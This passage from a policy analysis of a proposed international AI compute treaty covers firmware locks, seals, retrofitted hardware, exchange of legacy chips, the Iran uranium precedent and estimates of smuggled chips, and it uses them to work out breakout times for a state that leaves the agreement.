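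The bigger problem is that a manufacturer that can sign firmware adding a lock can also sign firmware that removes it. If the United States broke the agreement, it could order Nvidia to issue firmware without the licence check, and China could give Huawei the same order. Adding a lock through an update would therefore restrain a country that relies on foreign chips much more than the country where the manufacturer is based. Requiring several governments to approve each licence wouldn't fix this if the manufacturer alone could still replace the firmware that checks the licences.

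### Seals and locks added later

Engineers could also add hardware to the servers that hold existing AI chips. *Technical Options* discusses plugging a small monitoring processor into a spare slot in the server, where it might read the AI chip's memory. A more promising option is to replace the network card, which carries data between servers. Amazon already uses its own cards with Nvidia's 72-chip racks, so a company other than Nvidia could probably make a card that checks or blocks traffic.

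Chips inside a rack, however, exchange data over separate fast links, and a network card can monitor only the traffic that leaves the rack. A rack of 72 GB300s has a capacity of 180 H100e, more than enough to fine-tune a model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds it practical to tap connections between servers but very difficult to tap those between individual chips. A tap that carries 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so inspectors could keep only samples, and encryption might make those unreadable.

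An owner could also replace the modified card with an ordinary one. A tamper-evident enclosure around the hardware leaves a visible trace when someone opens it, while a tamper-responsive one, as in the flexHEG design, can disable the accelerator.

Seals and cameras are much easier to add. Nuclear inspectors have long used both, and most data centres already have cameras. *Technical Options* says that an expert can defeat some older seals, but that it would be hard to do this to a large fraction of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing. Seals could therefore save the other parties weeks in detecting a secret breakout.

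Seals don't delay a state that breaks out openly. Once it has announced its departure from the treaty, cameras won't deter its engineers from cutting the seals, and the chips work just as well afterwards. Only a mechanism that stops the chips from working would delay it.

Tamper-resistant enclosures exist for small security processors. IBM and a company called Private Machines sell devices with the highest physical security rating under a US government standard, but there is no public knowledge of how well they would withstand a state's engineers. An AI accelerator is harder to enclose because it gives off so much heat. One design needs no battery because it derives a secret key from the electrical properties of the enclosure, so opening the enclosure destroys the key. But if that key only protects the chip's firmware, a single leaked copy of the firmware could unlock every chip.

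The draft treaty proposal cites an estimate of two to five years to develop mechanisms that could resist a capable state trying to evade detection. It adds that retrofitting might then take another one to two years if the chips' locations were already known. Work that started on the mandate date would finish three to seven years later, long after old chips had stopped being the fastest route to a frontier-sized run. Retrofits would still be useful against dangerous runs of a fixed size, but to help against runs at a moving frontier, engineers would have to develop them before the mandate, alongside the features for new chips.

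### Gathering, exchanging and destroying chips

The draft treaty would require every cluster above 16 H100e to be in a monitored site. Large data centres could stay where they are, with inspectors and cameras added. Companies would move clusters below 1,000 H100e into larger sites but could still own the chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers do now. Some countries might have to build more space first.

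Gathering the chips together makes them easier to monitor and switch off. Cutting the power to a whole site, which Koopmanschap and Barten treat as a reliable last resort, is reliable only while the host government cooperates. In an open breakout, that government could expel the inspectors and turn the power back on.

Moving scattered clusters into a few large buildings could even make the chips more useful to a state that breaks out, because the state could power and connect a larger fraction of them. That fraction is part of the earlier formula for breakout stock. Aarne and Petrie would instead limit the size of unprotected clusters, which keeps the fraction low but leaves more places to inspect. The limit seems better against a frontier-sized run, at least if rebuilding the links between clusters would take months. It offers little protection against work that needs only a few servers,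 so gathering the chips makes more sense in that case.

Removing the old chips from the state's possession avoids this dilemma. Owners would want compensation, and exchanging the chips for protected ones would let them keep their computing capacity. The exchange would shorten breakout time only slightly. In the table, breakout takes 188 days if 90% of the old chips are exchanged, compared with 192 if the state gets nothing in return.

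Exchanging legacy chips for protected ones would also cut the legacy share far more cheaply than dilution. Suppose a mandate at the start of 2027 left 53 million H100e of legacy chips worldwide. Replacing 90% of them one for one would take about 48 million H100e of protected chips and cost roughly $525 billion at late-2025 prices. Legacy chips would then make up 10% of the total, and reaching that share by only adding protected chips would take ten times as many. But 48 million H100e is more than the world probably made in 2026, so an exchange would use chips that AI companies want for expansion. Governments could start with the states and sites that worry them most. Replacing 2 million H100e would cost about $22 billion.

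If owners resell their old chips, the chips become part of another country's legacy stock. The draft treaty would count even broken chips as working until inspectors certified their destruction, and it would ban salvaging parts without permission. These rules seem sensible, since a chip with a failed memory module might still supply spare parts. Governments could also buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them.

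### Iran's uranium

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a precedent for lengthening breakout time by removing stock. Before the deal, American officials estimated that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two to three months. In December 2015 Iran shipped more than 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and received natural uranium in return. John Kerry, then US secretary of state, said the shipment more than tripled breakout time. Iran also put about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, into monitored storage. American officials expected the combined measures to keep breakout time at a year or more.

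The exchange resembles a swap of old chips for protected ones. Iran received uranium it could use for civilian purposes but would have to enrich from scratch to make a bomb. Each side could also verify the trade by weighing and testing the uranium, without trusting a seal.

The gain was lost after the United States left the deal in 2018. Iran exceeded its 300-kilogram limit on enriched uranium the following year, and by early 2023 a senior Pentagon official put Iran's breakout time at about 12 days. Iran could rebuild its stock because it still had centrifuges. A state without advanced chip factories couldn't replace its old accelerators this way, but China could. If China left an agreement and Huawei made unlocked chips at a rate of 900,000 H100e a year, China would have 160,000 H100e in a little over two months.

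The comparison fails over time because old chips lose their value for frontier work much faster than uranium loses its value for bombs. Uranium-235, the part used in bombs, has a half-life of about 700 million years, and a bomb needs as much of it in one decade as in the next. The next table shows how much breakout time the other parties would gain in the illustration if they had removed 90% of the old chips by each date.

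| Years after the mandate date | Breakout time, no removal | Breakout time, 90% removed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 days | 72 days | 65 days |
| 1 | 39 | 192 | 153 |
| 2 | 184 | 210 | 26 |
| 3 | 229 | 240 | 11 |

A programme to remove existing chips would close the route to a frontier-sized training run five months sooner if it finished within the first year, but very little sooner if it took three years.

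For a state aiming at a fixed level of AI ability, old chips are more dangerous than uranium in one respect, because the number needed falls over time. If the computing required falls threefold each year, then after three years 6,000 H100e could match the result of a Grok 4-sized run in 90 days. That is 0.3% of the state's original 2 million, so even removing 99% would leave enough.

### Chips that nobody declares

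Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips a census might miss. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. This is probably Epoch AI's figure of 466,000. Epoch's median estimate in H100 equivalents is higher, at 660,000, because many of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which each count as more than one H100.

Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists have reported as diverted from legitimate supply chains or missing from their buyers' data centres, then adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases. It also multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese market by the volume each probably handled. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000 H100e respectively, which are reasonably close given how patchy the evidence is.

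Known smuggling cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100e, but the estimate of the total depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators and reporters detect a quarter of it, with a range of 10% to 80%. CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

A census could detect some smuggled chips by comparing the trade records of importing and exporting countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI finds this difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

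A treaty could still account for smuggled chips. Chinese law doesn't forbid the sale of chips exported in violation of American rules, so Beijing could declare them without prosecuting their owners. Some owners might still not report their chips for fear of American penalties, and an amnesty would probably lead more of them to do so.

The next table shows what different gaps would mean for a world stock of 20 million H100e. The training times are minimums because they assume that one state holds all the missing chips and can link them efficiently.

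| Share missing | Missing capacity | Run the size of Grok 4's | Frontier-sized run a year later | Hidden sites needed, at 10,000 H100e each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200,000 H100e | 72 days | 389 days | 20 |
| 5% | 1 million | 14 days | 78 days | 100 |
| 10% | 2 million | 7 days | 39 days | 200 |

The roughly one million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten consider unaccounted for would correspond to the 5% row. Those chips probably belong to many owners in many countries, and a state that wanted to use them would have to collect them first. Running 100 hidden sites would also take thousands of technicians and suppliers, any of whom might talk. By the start of 2027 the stock will probably be above 50 million H100e, and each percentage point of it that is missing will then amount to more than 500,000 H100e.

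A register that covers nearly all the world's chips can still miss a large share of one country's. If China declared everything except its smuggled chips, the register would omit about 3% of the world's capacity but a third of China's. On Epoch AI's median estimate, those chips could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in 22 days. The 90% range of the estimate gives nine to 50 days.

How accurate a census must be also depends on the country. If a state could not use any of its declared chips, the census would have to account for 92% of China's end-of-2025 stock, and almost 99% of the United States' stock, to keep each country's undeclared chips below the 160,000 H100e that would allow a 90-day breakout on the mandate date.
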